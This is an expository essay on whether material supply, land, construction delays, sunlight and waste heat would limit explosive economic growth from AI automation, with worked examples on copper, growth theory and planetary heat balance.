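# Materials, land and construction speed as limits on rapid economic growth

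## What has to grow when an economy grows fast

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. World output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Some economists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence could raise that rate about tenfold. They argue that the supply of workers now limits how much a country can produce, and that AI systems and robots able to do all human work would remove this limit, because factories can make robots much faster than a population grows. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when a year's world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, so a rebound from a crash does not count.

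Production needs more than workers, though. An economy whose output rises 30% a year needs close to 30% more metal, electricity, machinery and floor space every year, unless producers learn to use less of them per unit of output. The mines and furnaces that supply metal take years to build. Nobody can add much to the total supply of land, so economists call it a fixed factor. These requirements might slow very fast growth a little, slow it a lot, or stop it.

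### From ore to a working plant

A robot arm in a factory that makes more robot arms has motors that move its joints, and each motor contains coils of copper wire. A mill drew that wire from copper rod, which was made from cathode, the slabs of 99.99% pure copper that a refinery produces (International Copper Association, 2023). The refinery made the cathode from blister copper, the rough product of a smelter, which is 97% to 99% pure according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The smelter made the blister copper from concentrate, a powder containing 18% to 45% copper. A plant near the mine produced the concentrate by grinding ore and separating the copper minerals from the rest.

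*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) puts the average grade of copper ore today (the share of copper in the rock) at roughly 0.5%, so producing a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore or more.

Extra capacity at one stage of production is of little use without room at the next. According to Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, the United States had 26 copper mines in 2025 but only two smelters that work from ore. Both smelters underwent planned maintenance that year, which Flanagan gives as the reason the country's output of refined copper fell by about 9%. Mining and refining are also concentrated in different countries. Chile mined 5.3 million tonnes in 2025 and refined 1.7 million, while China mined 1.8 million and refined 14 million. A new mine in Chile therefore can't add to the world's supply of copper wire until a smelter,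 quite possibly in China, has room for its concentrate.

Besides copper, the arm needs steel, aluminium, bearings, chips and sensors, each with its own supply chain. It also needs a building, a power connection, and other machines on either side of it. The last step is commissioning, which means testing and tuning the finished plant until it produces at its planned rate and quality. Until commissioning is finished, the plant uses metal, machines and labour without adding to output.

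The supply chain is also circular. Mines need excavators, smelters need electrical equipment, and the factories that make both need copper. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar gave the name "industrial explosion" to accelerating growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. They picture a whole array of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the array could reproduce, and they do not expect individual robots to copy themselves. So the whole array has to double, including whichever essential part is slowest to expand.

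### Growth rates and doubling times

Anything that grows at a steady continuous rate g doubles in 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Published growth rates usually compound once a year, so they have to be converted to continuous rates first. Growth of 30% a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 0.26, which gives a doubling time of 0.69/0.26, or about 2.6 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
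|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

The 10% row roughly matches the growth China sustained while it was catching up with richer countries, and Erdil and Besiroglu put China's best single years at around 15%. World copper mine output has grown much more slowly, by an average of 3.14% a year between 1900 and 2023, according to MetalsWire's *Global Copper Mine Production Grows Steadily, Latin America Dominates Output* (2024), which reports data from the International Copper Study Group (ICSG). At that rate, output doubles about every 22 years.

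### How much copper one doubling takes

A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount people add or use per year. The copper now in wires, pipes and motors is a stock, while the copper that miners dig up this year is a flow. Metals accumulate, unlike food, most of which comes from the current year's harvest. ICSG's *Long Term Availability of Copper* stresses that using copper does not consume it and that most applications hold it for decades. An economy that doubles its machines, buildings and power grids without changing their designs has to double the copper in them.

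Binder puts all the copper ever mined at about 800 million tonnes. Flanagan estimates that mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025. To double the total ever mined in one year, mines would have to produce about 35 times their 2025 output.

Mines now add just under 3% a year to the total amount of copper ever mined, which is close to the long-run growth rate of mining itself. The two rates are close because, in steady growth, annual output equals the growth rate times the total already mined. Today's mines are therefore about the right size for an economy that grows at 3% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require roughly 240 million tonnes of new copper in the first year, ten times what the mines now produce. ICSG counts 396 million tonnes mined between 2000 and 2022, about half of Binder's all-time figure, so the most recent doubling of the total took a little over two decades.

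The figure of 35 is rough and could be too low or too high. Cathles and Simon (2024), in *Copper Mining and Vehicle Electrification*, count 757 million tonnes mined up to 2018. Adding output since then brings the total to about 900 million tonnes and the multiple to nearly 40. But Binder assumes that nearly all of this metal is still in use. The International Copper Association (2018), using a model from the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, estimates that only two-thirds of the copper mined since 1900 is. Doubling that smaller stock would take about 26 times present annual output. Recycling supplies about a third of the copper that manufacturers use each year, according to Philibert and Arndt (2025) in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*, but reusing old copper does not enlarge the stock.

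This example is about pace and doesn't show whether the ground holds enough copper. Flanagan lists reserves, the copper that companies could mine profitably today, at 980 million tonnes.

It also assumes that everything doubles at once, which advocates of fast growth don't expect. An automated industrial sector could double every year while the economy around it barely changed. Suppose such a sector starts with 1% of the world's copper, or 8 million tonnes. Its first doubling takes another 8 million, about a third of a year's mining. The next takes 16 million, and the one after that 32 million, more than the world's mines now produce in a year. The copper needed for a doubling reaches 35 times current annual mine output only after seven or eight doublings, so mining has that long to expand.

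The sector would also need a different mix of goods from the economy that built it. Flanagan quotes Copper Development Association figures showing that building construction takes 42% of the copper products used in the United States, while industrial machinery takes only 7%. Building more robot factories would not require a matching increase in household plumbing. In a simple model in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, investors put a share of national output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output takes about five years to double if that share is 13%, and about twelve years if it is 0.1%.

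For this reason, a claim that "output doubles every year" should specify which measure of output it uses. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 30% refers to gross world product, the money value of everything the world produces. Binder measures physical quantities and does not convert them into money, arguing that prices would change beyond recognition once machines made everything.

### Ceilings, slower growth and delays

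Physical requirements can hold back growth in three ways, and using evidence for one as evidence for another easily leads to mistaken arguments.

A ceiling is a level of output that an economy cannot pass because some input is in fixed supply or has run out. Land is the usual example. Erdil and Besiroglu put urban and built-up land at about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. The built-up area could double about six times before it filled that space. If built-up land grew as fast as output, this would take 16 years at 30% growth a year and about 140 years at 3%. The ceiling is the same at both rates, and it need not slow growth until the economy comes near it.

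Expensive capital lowers the steady rate at which an economy can grow, and this effect has no such end point. The rate depends on capital intensity, the value of equipment and structures needed for each unit of yearly output. If a dollar of yearly output takes two dollars of capital, and the owners reinvest every dollar, the capital stock can grow by at most half in a year, before allowing for wear. If it takes four dollars, the limit is a quarter. Davidson and Hadshar's figures for US manufacturing in 2022 imply about two dollars. Poorer ore raises capital intensity, since a mine that has to move twice as much rock for each tonne of metal needs more trucks and bigger mills.

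A delay postpones growth without changing its later pace. If permits hold up the first automated factories for five years, output follows the same curve five years later. Much of the evidence on delays is reported as lead times, which run from the decision or order to delivery or first production and include waiting, permits and building. Build time covers only the physical work and can be much shorter. Suppose a manufacturer takes three months to build each transformer, can make 100 a year, and has a backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) of 200. A new customer would wait about two years. More production lines would shorten that wait, but each transformer would still take three months to build.

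A construction delay that recurs with every new plant lowers the growth rate, so a long delay for only the first plant may matter much less than a moderate delay for every plant. Suppose an economy would double every year if capital started producing as soon as it was paid for. If every machine and building instead took two years to build, with the full cost paid at the start, the economy would double only every two years. If g₀ is the continuous growth rate without any lag, the rate g with a lag of L years solves g = g₀e^(−gL), ignoring wear. Real projects spread their spending over the build, so Binder takes the effective lag to be about half the construction time.

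### Four views of the limits

Some writers expect metal depletion to limit economic growth. Companies tend to mine the richest deposits first, and these writers argue that metals will eventually become too scarce, or take too much energy to extract, for growth to continue. Philibert and Arndt, who reject this conclusion, cite a 2020 projection by Hache and colleagues in which humanity uses up to 89% of known copper resources by 2050.

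A fixed supply of land could limit growth even if metal never ran short. The economist David Ricardo argued in the early nineteenth century that the limited supply of good farmland would eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu raise the same concern about an automated economy and extend it to energy and slow-growing capital, but they think these inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth.

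Others think slow construction would delay growth by years or decades. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, objects that explosive growth assumes data centers need no time for permits and firms change their methods at once, when such changes have often taken decades. The geologists Cathles and Simon make a similar argument about copper alone. They say copper is plentiful, but the mines that opened between 2019 and 2022 took an average of 23 years to get from discovery to operation. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects a delay, but because the tasks AI cannot yet do would hold back the rest.

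Against all of these, Binder and, more tentatively, Davidson and Hadshar hold that no physical limit prevents a doubling time of about a year once machines can do all the work. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an automated sector could make every input it needs, including its own robot workers, and that mining is too small a part of the economy for more expensive ore to slow growth much. Binder does expect cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and estimates that an economy without any fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

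## Growth theory with fixed land and exhaustible resources

Economists first studied the limits to growth in agriculture. David Ricardo reasoned that farmers work the most fertile land first. As the population grows, they move on to poorer soil and put more workers on the fields they already have. Each extra worker then adds less grain than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns. Owners of good land collect more rent, profits shrink, and eventually nobody gains by investing more. Ricardo's contemporary Thomas Malthus argued that when wages rise above what a family needs to live on, the population grows, and the larger workforce pushes wages back down.

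A production function, which is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs, shows how strong the effect is. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe production before industrialisation as

Y = A × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × T^0.3

where Y is output, K capital, N labour and T land. A is productivity, which rises when people learn to get more from the same inputs. In competitive markets each exponent is also that input's share of income, so landowners here receive 30%. Hansen and Prescott lacked good data on early income shares and chose these values as plausible. If capital and labour both double on the same land, output rises only 2^0.7 times, or 1.62 times, and output per worker falls by 19%.

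English records fit this picture well until about 1800. Wages adjusted for prices were the same in 1264 as they were on average from 1750 to 1800. Between 1410 and 1510, when the population was about a third below its trend after the Black Death, wages were more than 50% above their normal level. Rents rose and fell with the population. But between 1780 and 1989, output per hour of work rose 22-fold even though the British population grew fivefold.

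Hansen and Prescott explain the break with a factory technology, Y = A × K^0.4 × N^0.6, which needs no land. It is available from the start, but its productivity is at first too low to be profitable. Productivity keeps rising, and firms start to build factories once it passes a threshold set by wages and the cost of capital. In their simulation, it takes three generations for the share of capital and labour in the old technology to drop below 1%. As a check, they report that the value of US farmland fell from 88% of the country's yearly output in 1870 to 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990.

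The model shows how an economy can escape a land limit, but it can't show that an industrial economy a hundred times larger would have enough land, because Hansen and Prescott assume that factories use none. They also assume that both technologies make the same good, so factory output can fully replace food. The farmland figures are better evidence, though they leave out the land under cities.

### Running down an exhaustible resource

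Unlike land, oil runs out as it is used. In the early 1970s, several economists asked whether an economy could maintain its output while using up a resource it needs. Their answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When it is exactly 1, economists call the formula relating inputs to output a Cobb-Douglas production function. Both of Hansen and Prescott's technologies have this form.

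In *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973, published in a journal in 1974), Solow studied whether consumption per person could stay constant for ever. Suppose production is Cobb-Douglas, with exponent a on capital and b on the resource, and population and technology are constant. If people add the same amount of capital every year, output stays constant when yearly resource use falls in proportion to t^(−a/b), where t is time. Total use over all future years is finite only if a is greater than b. A finite stock can therefore support constant output for ever if capital's share of income exceeds the resource's share.

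Dasgupta and Heal, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), allowed the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource to differ from 1. If it is above 1, capital can replace the resource entirely. If it is below 1, output cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the resource flow, however much capital there is. Total output over all time from a finite stock is then finite, so without technical progress output must eventually fall towards zero. Hamilton, in *Sustainable Development, the Hartwick Rule and Optimal Growth*, later confirmed that consumption declines when the elasticity is below 1, and that the Cobb-Douglas case has a maximum constant level of consumption.

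Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, named three forces that work against resource limits: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale. In the Cobb-Douglas case, consumption per person can hold steady despite a growing population if technical change raises productivity faster than the resource's income share times the rate of population growth. With a 5% share and a population growing 1% a year, productivity growth of just over 0.05% a year is enough.

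These results rest on a strong assumption about how far capital can physically replace resources. If capital's share is 30% and the resource's is 5%, doubling capital lets the economy produce the same output with one sixty-fourth of the resource. That is hard to believe for a material such as the steel in a bridge. The ecological economists Herman Daly and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen rejected the whole approach on such grounds in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, a conference volume edited by Smith (1979), arguing that physical laws make natural resources essential and that the standard models need substantial changes.

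Stiglitz, writing in the same volume, noted that reuse can make the net use of a metal much smaller than the gross use. The 1974 models therefore suit oil better than copper. A perfectly recycled metal would behave more like land, since its total stock would be fixed but would not shrink.

### A worked example with land

The 1974 papers were about sustaining consumption, but the same formulas apply to fast growth. Suppose machines do all the work, so that capital and land are the only inputs. Land receives 5% of income, its quantity can't change, and capital, land and output all start at 1. With an elasticity of 1,

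Y = K^0.95 × T^0.05

If capital grows 100-fold, output grows by a factor of 100^0.95, or about 79. That is only about a fifth less than it would have been if the supply of land were not fixed.

For any other constant elasticity σ, the formula is

Y = (0.95 × K^ρ + 0.05 × T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/T)

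With 100 units of capital and one of land, output is 1/(0.0095 + 0.05), or about 17. Adding capital shrinks only the first term in the denominator, so output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when capital has grown 100-fold | Highest possible output | Land's share of income by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | no limit | 0.5% |
| 1 | 79 | no limit | 5% |
| 0.75 | 61 | 8,000 | 20% |
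| 0.5 | 17 | 20 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | nearly 100% |

Growth slows well before output reaches the ceiling. Suppose owners reinvest a constant share of output and capital does not wear out. With an elasticity of 1, the economy still grows at 79% of its original rate when capital has increased 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the growth rate has halved by the time output is about 6.6 times its starting level, and it is below 3% of its original value when capital has increased 100-fold. A 6.6-fold increase in output is still a great deal of growth, and would take an economy expanding by 30% a year about seven years.

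### Why a small cost share proves little

All five rows of the table start from the same 5% share, but the increases in output range from 2.7-fold to 91-fold. An input's share of income measures the effect of a small change. With a 5% share, 1% more land raises output by about 0.05%, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The share alone does not determine how much output rises when every other input grows 100-fold.

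A low share can reflect temporary abundance. When the elasticity is below 1, an input in ample supply is cheap and earns little, but its share rises as the other inputs outgrow it. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, land's share would have been only about 0.5% when capital was a tenth of its starting size, so land would have looked negligible in the accounts at that time.

Changes in a share over time are more informative than its level. If land were hard to replace and nobody found ways to save it, its share should have risen as the United States accumulated capital. Instead, the value of farmland relative to output fell by nine-tenths. Higher yields and the shift of spending from food to goods that need little farmland each explain part of the fall. Both substitute for land in a broad sense, and both took more than a century.

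### A fixed factor after full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, put a fixed factor into a model of an economy that AI gradually automates. Once machines can do every task, or nearly every task, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital. Output is then

Y = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1−α)

where L is labour and M stands for minerals or matter. In their main model, which has no M, output grows by 18% a year after full automation and never slows down.

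Adding M ends the growth. As capital accumulates around a fixed amount of M, each new machine adds less output, so the return on capital falls. People stop adding capital when the return only just covers wear (10% in the main simulations) and their preference for consuming now rather than later (4%), which is a return of 14%. Wages fall to the same level as the return on a unit of capital. The owners of M gain because they keep a constant share of a larger output.

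The fixed factor, M, hurts workers even if some tasks are never automated. In a simulation where automation proceeds at its traditional pace and M has a 10% share, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25. Without M, wages in the same scenario rise forever. The difference arises because M discourages investment while automation continues, leaving the economy with too little capital to keep the remaining human tasks valuable.

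How soon growth stops depends on the elasticity of substitution between M and everything else, which Korinek and Suh set to 1 for convenience. Suppose capital earns 45% when automation is complete, M's share is 10%, and investment stops when the return falls to 14%. With an elasticity of 1, that happens only after capital has grown about 118,000-fold and output about 37,000-fold, so it would not prevent explosive growth. With an elasticity of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, investment stops after capital has grown ninefold and output fivefold, which is half the tenfold increase in output that is technically possible.

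Technical progress would counteract the fixed factor. In a separate version of the model that leaves out M, automated research makes output rise towards infinity in finite time. Korinek and Suh leave a model with both effects to future work. In a simple case with steady productivity growth and an elasticity of 1, long-run output growth equals productivity growth divided by M's share. If that share is 10%, productivity growth of 3% a year would support output growth of 30% a year. With an elasticity below 1, it would support only 3% in the long run.

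### Can growth accelerate before the limits bind?

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually stop growth, but ask whether this would happen before growth became explosive. Since the beginning of agriculture, the growth rate of the world economy has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30-fold). They count one new bottleneck in that time, the limit on how fast the human population can grow. Using a statistical rule for the chance of rare events, they estimate a probability of 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40%, that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up a further tenfold.

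A prior based on a single event isn't very reliable. The same rule would give 25% if the historical acceleration had covered three orders of magnitude, and 50% if it had covered one. Erdil and Besiroglu start from 40% and revise it downwards after looking at particular inputs. They conclude that such inputs are "unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%.

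Part of their case comes from a model in which output is invested in research as well as machines. Growth in this model accelerates without limit if d + r is greater than 1, where d is the returns to scale on inputs that investment can enlarge and r measures how readily research spending raises productivity. A study of US data by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that r is about 0.32, so d has to exceed about 0.68. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, this means growth can accelerate if fixed factors receive less than about 32% of income. The 30% that Hansen and Prescott assign to land before industrialisation is just below that limit.

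That wide margin depends on d staying constant, but d falls as capital accumulates if the elasticity is below 1. In the land example with an elasticity of 0.5, land's share passes 32% once capital has grown about ninefold and output about 6.4-fold. After that, the condition for acceleration no longer holds unless researchers find ways to save land in particular. Growth could still have been very fast up to that point, which is all Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion requires.

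They argue that enough land and energy are unused for output to grow at least 100-fold without gains in efficiency, and that this would permit explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. A 100-fold increase over 20 years averages 26% a year, a little below their 30% threshold for explosive growth, and their figures for built-up land allow only a 67-fold increase, which averages 23%. Growth would probably be uneven, though, and a single year above 30% meets their definition. Their energy figures are also inconsistent, implying in one place that humanity uses about 0.1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and giving 0.01% in another, but land runs out first on either figure.

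Ricardo's more serious objection would have been that counting unused land treats every square kilometre as equally useful. Builders have already taken many of the best sites near ports, rivers and cities, so costs could climb long before the space was full.

Unlike land, capital can be produced, but producing it takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu model investment that responds gradually to savings. If the average delay is about as long as the economy's growth timescale (the inverse of its continuous growth rate), growth falls to 62% of the rate without delays. They conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored", but it matters near their 30% threshold for explosive growth. In their calculation of how fast a digital workforce could expand, a savings rate of 20% is just enough for 30% growth. An average delay of 3.3 years would cut growth to about 19%, and the economy would have to save 40%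 of its output to get back to 30%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, so delays of this length don't rule out explosive growth, but they make it considerably harder to achieve.

They also argue that explosive growth requires only twice the growth rate of China's best years. But China could buy ore, machines and designs from the rest of the world while it grew. The world as a whole has no outside supplier, so China is a weaker precedent than it looks.

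### What the elasticity depends on

The effects of a given elasticity of substitution can be worked out from theory, but the elasticity itself has to be measured, and small errors matter enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review that found plausible values between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. The range for land may differ. If it were the same, and land's share were 5%, the highest possible output would be between 12 times and about 500 million times the starting level.

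Even a precise measurement of the elasticity of substitution today might not help. As Stiglitz explained in the volume edited by Smith, capital may replace a resource easily while the resource is plentiful and hardly at all once it is scarce. Conversely, firms may find a resource hard to replace at present and then, when it becomes expensive enough, switch to a technology that does without it. For an exhaustible resource, the outcome depends on the elasticity as use approaches zero, and nobody has observed an economy in that condition.

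The elasticity also depends on how much time people have to adjust. A factory owner facing higher land prices can do little in the first year, but can put up a taller building within five years and perhaps redesign the production process within twenty. Estimates from slow-growing economies include many such adjustments. An economy that doubled every year would have to make them much faster to get the same benefit.

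## How much land, sunlight and heat capacity industry would need

Theory can't settle how soon a fixed supply of land would slow growth, but measurements show that industry occupies very little of it. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) puts farmland at 48 million km², a third of all land. Cities, excluding their roads, cover 0.6% of land, according to the European Space Agency's *Tracking urban expansion in hazard-prone areas*. The 2.75 billion buildings mapped in *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) cover about 507,000 km². *World's constructed areas expanding twice as fast as the population since 1975* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, implies almost the same area, with 63 m² of built-up land for each of 8.2 billion people. The figures for cities and buildings are both below the 1.5 million km² that Erdil and Besiroglu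 assumed, so their count of about six doublings is too low by at least most of a doubling.

Estimates for mines differ more. *New dataset sheds light on global impacts of mining*, from the Austrian research institute IIASA, describes a map that researchers drew by inspecting satellite images of more than 34,000 sites. It shows 101,583 km² of mining land. Mongabay's *New study reveals fine detail on location and scale of mining sites* (2023) reports another map that shows 65,585 km².

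The land used by factories is harder to measure. *Mapping 10-m Industrial Lands across 1000+ Global Large Cities, 2017–2023* (2025) notes that global maps of industrial land were lacking, and its own maps cover only large cities. The regional figures in *The Industrial Sprawl in China from 2010 to 2019* add up to about 11,450 km² of industrial land in 2019, when China produced about 28% of the world's manufactured goods by value. If factories elsewhere used as much land per dollar of output, a rough estimate for all the world's factory sites would be 40,000 km².

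| Use | Area (km²) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 48 million | 33% |
| Deserts and other barren land | 20 million | 14% |
| Cities, without roads | 900,000 | 0.6% |
| Buildings | 507,000 | 0.35% |
| Mines | 66,000 to 102,000 | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| Factory sites | roughly 40,000 | 0.03% |
| Solar farms | roughly 15,000 | 0.01% |

The solar figure is also an estimate. It comes from *Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which used satellite images to map 86,410 large solar installations. *Countries across the world use more land for golf courses* (2024) found that golf courses take up more land than either solar farms or wind farms in all of the ten countries with the most courses except China.

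### Power needs more room than production

American car assembly plants had 229 million square feet (21 km²) of floor in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Enclosed floorspace and number of establishment buildings, 2022* (2026). The US built about 10 million cars and light trucks that year, so a plant needs roughly 2 m² of floor for each vehicle it makes per year. Including the makers of parts, trucks, trains and ships raises this to about 10 m². All US chip plants have just over 8 km² of floor, and all US factories have about 1,150 km².

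Data centers are compact too. The developer Crusoe describes its campus in Abilene, Texas, as eight buildings with about 4 million square feet (0.37 km²) of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power capacity.

Supplying that power from sunlight takes far more space. Robinson and colleagues use two published estimates of a solar farm's peak power, 30 megawatts per km² (2013) and 69 megawatts per km² with panels that turn to follow the sun (2022). Because of nights and clouds, a farm in a sunny place averages about a quarter of its peak, or 17 megawatts per km² at the newer density. To run at full power, the Abilene campus would need a solar farm of about 70 km², nearly 200 times the campus's floor area.

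Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 million megawatts), counting all fuels. Solar farms delivering that much would cover about 1.2 million km². The land needed would be smaller than this because electric motors waste less energy than combustion engines do.

| What doubles | Area at the start | Doublings to fill deserts and barren land | Doublings to fill all ice-free land |
|---|---|---|---|
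| Factory sites | 40,000 km² | 9 | 12 |
| Solar farms supplying 20 terawatts | 1.2 million km² | 4 | 7 |

Solar farms would therefore run out of room about five doublings before factories did. If energy use grew 30% a year, solar farms would fill the deserts in 11 years and all ice-free land, including every farm and forest, in 18. An automated sector that started with 1% of the world's energy could double its use between six and seven more times than the world as a whole before reaching the same limits.

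These counts assume that land use per unit of output stays constant, but it has been falling. Solar farms more than doubled their power per km² between the two estimates. China's industrial land grew 32% from 2010 to 2019, while official growth rates imply that its industrial output rose by roughly 80%. Panels laid edge to edge in a desert could average about 50 megawatts per km², three times as much as current farms, which would allow another one and a half doublings.

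### What land earns and what it costs

Valentinyi and Herrendorf (2008), in *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sectoral Level*, estimated that about 5% of US income goes to land, as does 18% of the income from farming. Land looks more important as a share of wealth. Larson (2015), in *New Estimates of Value of Land of the United States*, valued the land of the 48 contiguous states at $23 trillion in 2009, about 1.6 times national output. Developed land made up 6% of the area and roughly half of the value.

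Most long-run evidence on land prices comes from housing. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Knoll, Schularick and Steger collected house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices hardly changed until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly. By comparing house prices with construction costs, they attributed about 80% of the rise since the Second World War to higher land prices.

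Ricardo would have predicted that land gets more expensive as an economy grows. But physical scarcity alone doesn't easily explain why prices rose mainly after 1950, since output also grew enormously between 1870 and 1950. Railways and cars kept bringing new land within reach of cities during that earlier period, and nothing comparable has happened since. House prices therefore mainly reflect the scarcity of land that is near jobs and legal to build on.

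Remote land is still cheap. American farmland averaged about $4,350 an acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture. An acre of solar farm at the newer density holds 0.28 megawatts of panels, which cost about $280,000 to install, so buying the land adds less than 2% to that cost. Land prices would have to rise many times over to affect the cost of solar power much, although a sector that doubled every year might push them up that far within a decade.

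### Permission to build

Economists can separate the effect of zoning from that of physical scarcity by comparing what buyers pay for an extra square metre of garden with the price per square metre of a vacant plot that comes with the right to build a house. If scarcity alone set the price of land, the two would be about equal. Gyourko and Krimmel (2021) made this comparison for US cities and found that regulation adds at least a typical household's yearly income to the price of a quarter-acre plot in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Seattle.

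Data centers and factories run into similar restrictions. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of US data center projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In Grünheide, near Berlin, residents voted in February 2024 against letting Tesla clear more forest to expand its car plant. The vote was not binding, and three months later the council approved a smaller plan. Grid access can matter as much as permission. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that large new data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection.

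None of these places had run out of land, and a developer who loses one site can usually look for another, so the disputes are mainly evidence of delay. Avoiding the most contested land may not cost much. *Minimizing habitat conflicts in meeting net-zero energy targets* modelled a large expansion of clean energy in the western United States and found that strict protection of land and sea raised energy costs by only about 3%, while greatly reducing conflicts likely to delay projects. However, the study assumed an expansion over decades, and builders who had to double their sites every year would soon use up the uncontested ones.

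### How much sunlight there is

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 174,000 terawatts. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, or 0.012% of that, so the lower of Erdil and Besiroglu's two inconsistent figures is correct. The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight and absorbs the rest, about 121,000 terawatts.

About 27,000 terawatts of sunlight reaches the Earth's land surface. If solar panels covered all the land and turned a fifth of that light into electricity, they would deliver about 5,400 terawatts, or eight doublings above present energy use. Nuclear power could exceed this limit, but it would add more heat.

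### How much heat the Earth can shed

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to calculate how much extra heat would warm the surface. In simplified notation, the balance is

F + Q = c × T⁴

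where F is absorbed sunlight, about 238 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, Q is the heat that people add, T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and c is a constant that includes the greenhouse effect. With c and F fixed, adding Q multiplies the temperature by (1 + Q/F)^(1/4). If Q is 1% of F, the multiplier is 1.0025. The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins, so the warming is 0.7 °C.

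Human energy use (Q) now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Reaching 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre, would take a 60-fold increase, which is just under six doublings.

| Human heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 4% | 240 | 7.9 | 2.8 °C |
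| 10% | 600 | 9.2 | 6.9 °C |

These temperatures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The gap could be wider for the whole planet. The usual central estimate is that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. At that ratio, 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually cause about 1.8 °C of warming. Those 2.4 watts are close to the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam give for the greenhouse gases people have added so far.

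Six doublings of energy use, if none of it came from sunlight or wind, would heat the planet about as strongly as all past emissions do now. At 30% growth a year, that would take 16 years. Much of the warming would arrive later, because the oceans take decades to heat up, so a fast-growing economy could pass a dangerous level of heat output before temperatures had risen to match. The added heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Reflecting 30.7% of incoming sunlight instead of 30% would cancel it, if governments agreed to try it, so output could keep growing beyond this point. If the added heat reached 10% of absorbed sunlight, the increase in reflection would have to be ten times as large.

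Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or coal power because the sunlight would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. Balbi and Lingam show that it still adds some, because panels are usually darker than the ground under them and absorb light that would have gone back to space. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, are therefore too generous in treating solar power as thermodynamically safe. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight, and a panel reflects 10% and converts 25% to electricity, the panel adds about as much heat as the electricity it generates. A nuclear or coal plant adds about three times as much heat per unit of electricity. Covering the world's deserts completely with panels would supply about 50 times present energy use and bring the extra heat to roughly 1% of absorbed sunlight.

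### Predictions that heat will bind early

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew 15% a year. They took that rate from the recent growth of data centers' power demand and applied it to all the energy humanity uses. In their figures, data centers use about 1.5% of electricity, or roughly a quarter of a percent of all energy. Starting the 15% growth from that smaller base would delay boiling by 40 years. Total energy use has grown about 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate, by their formula, boiling would take about 470 years.

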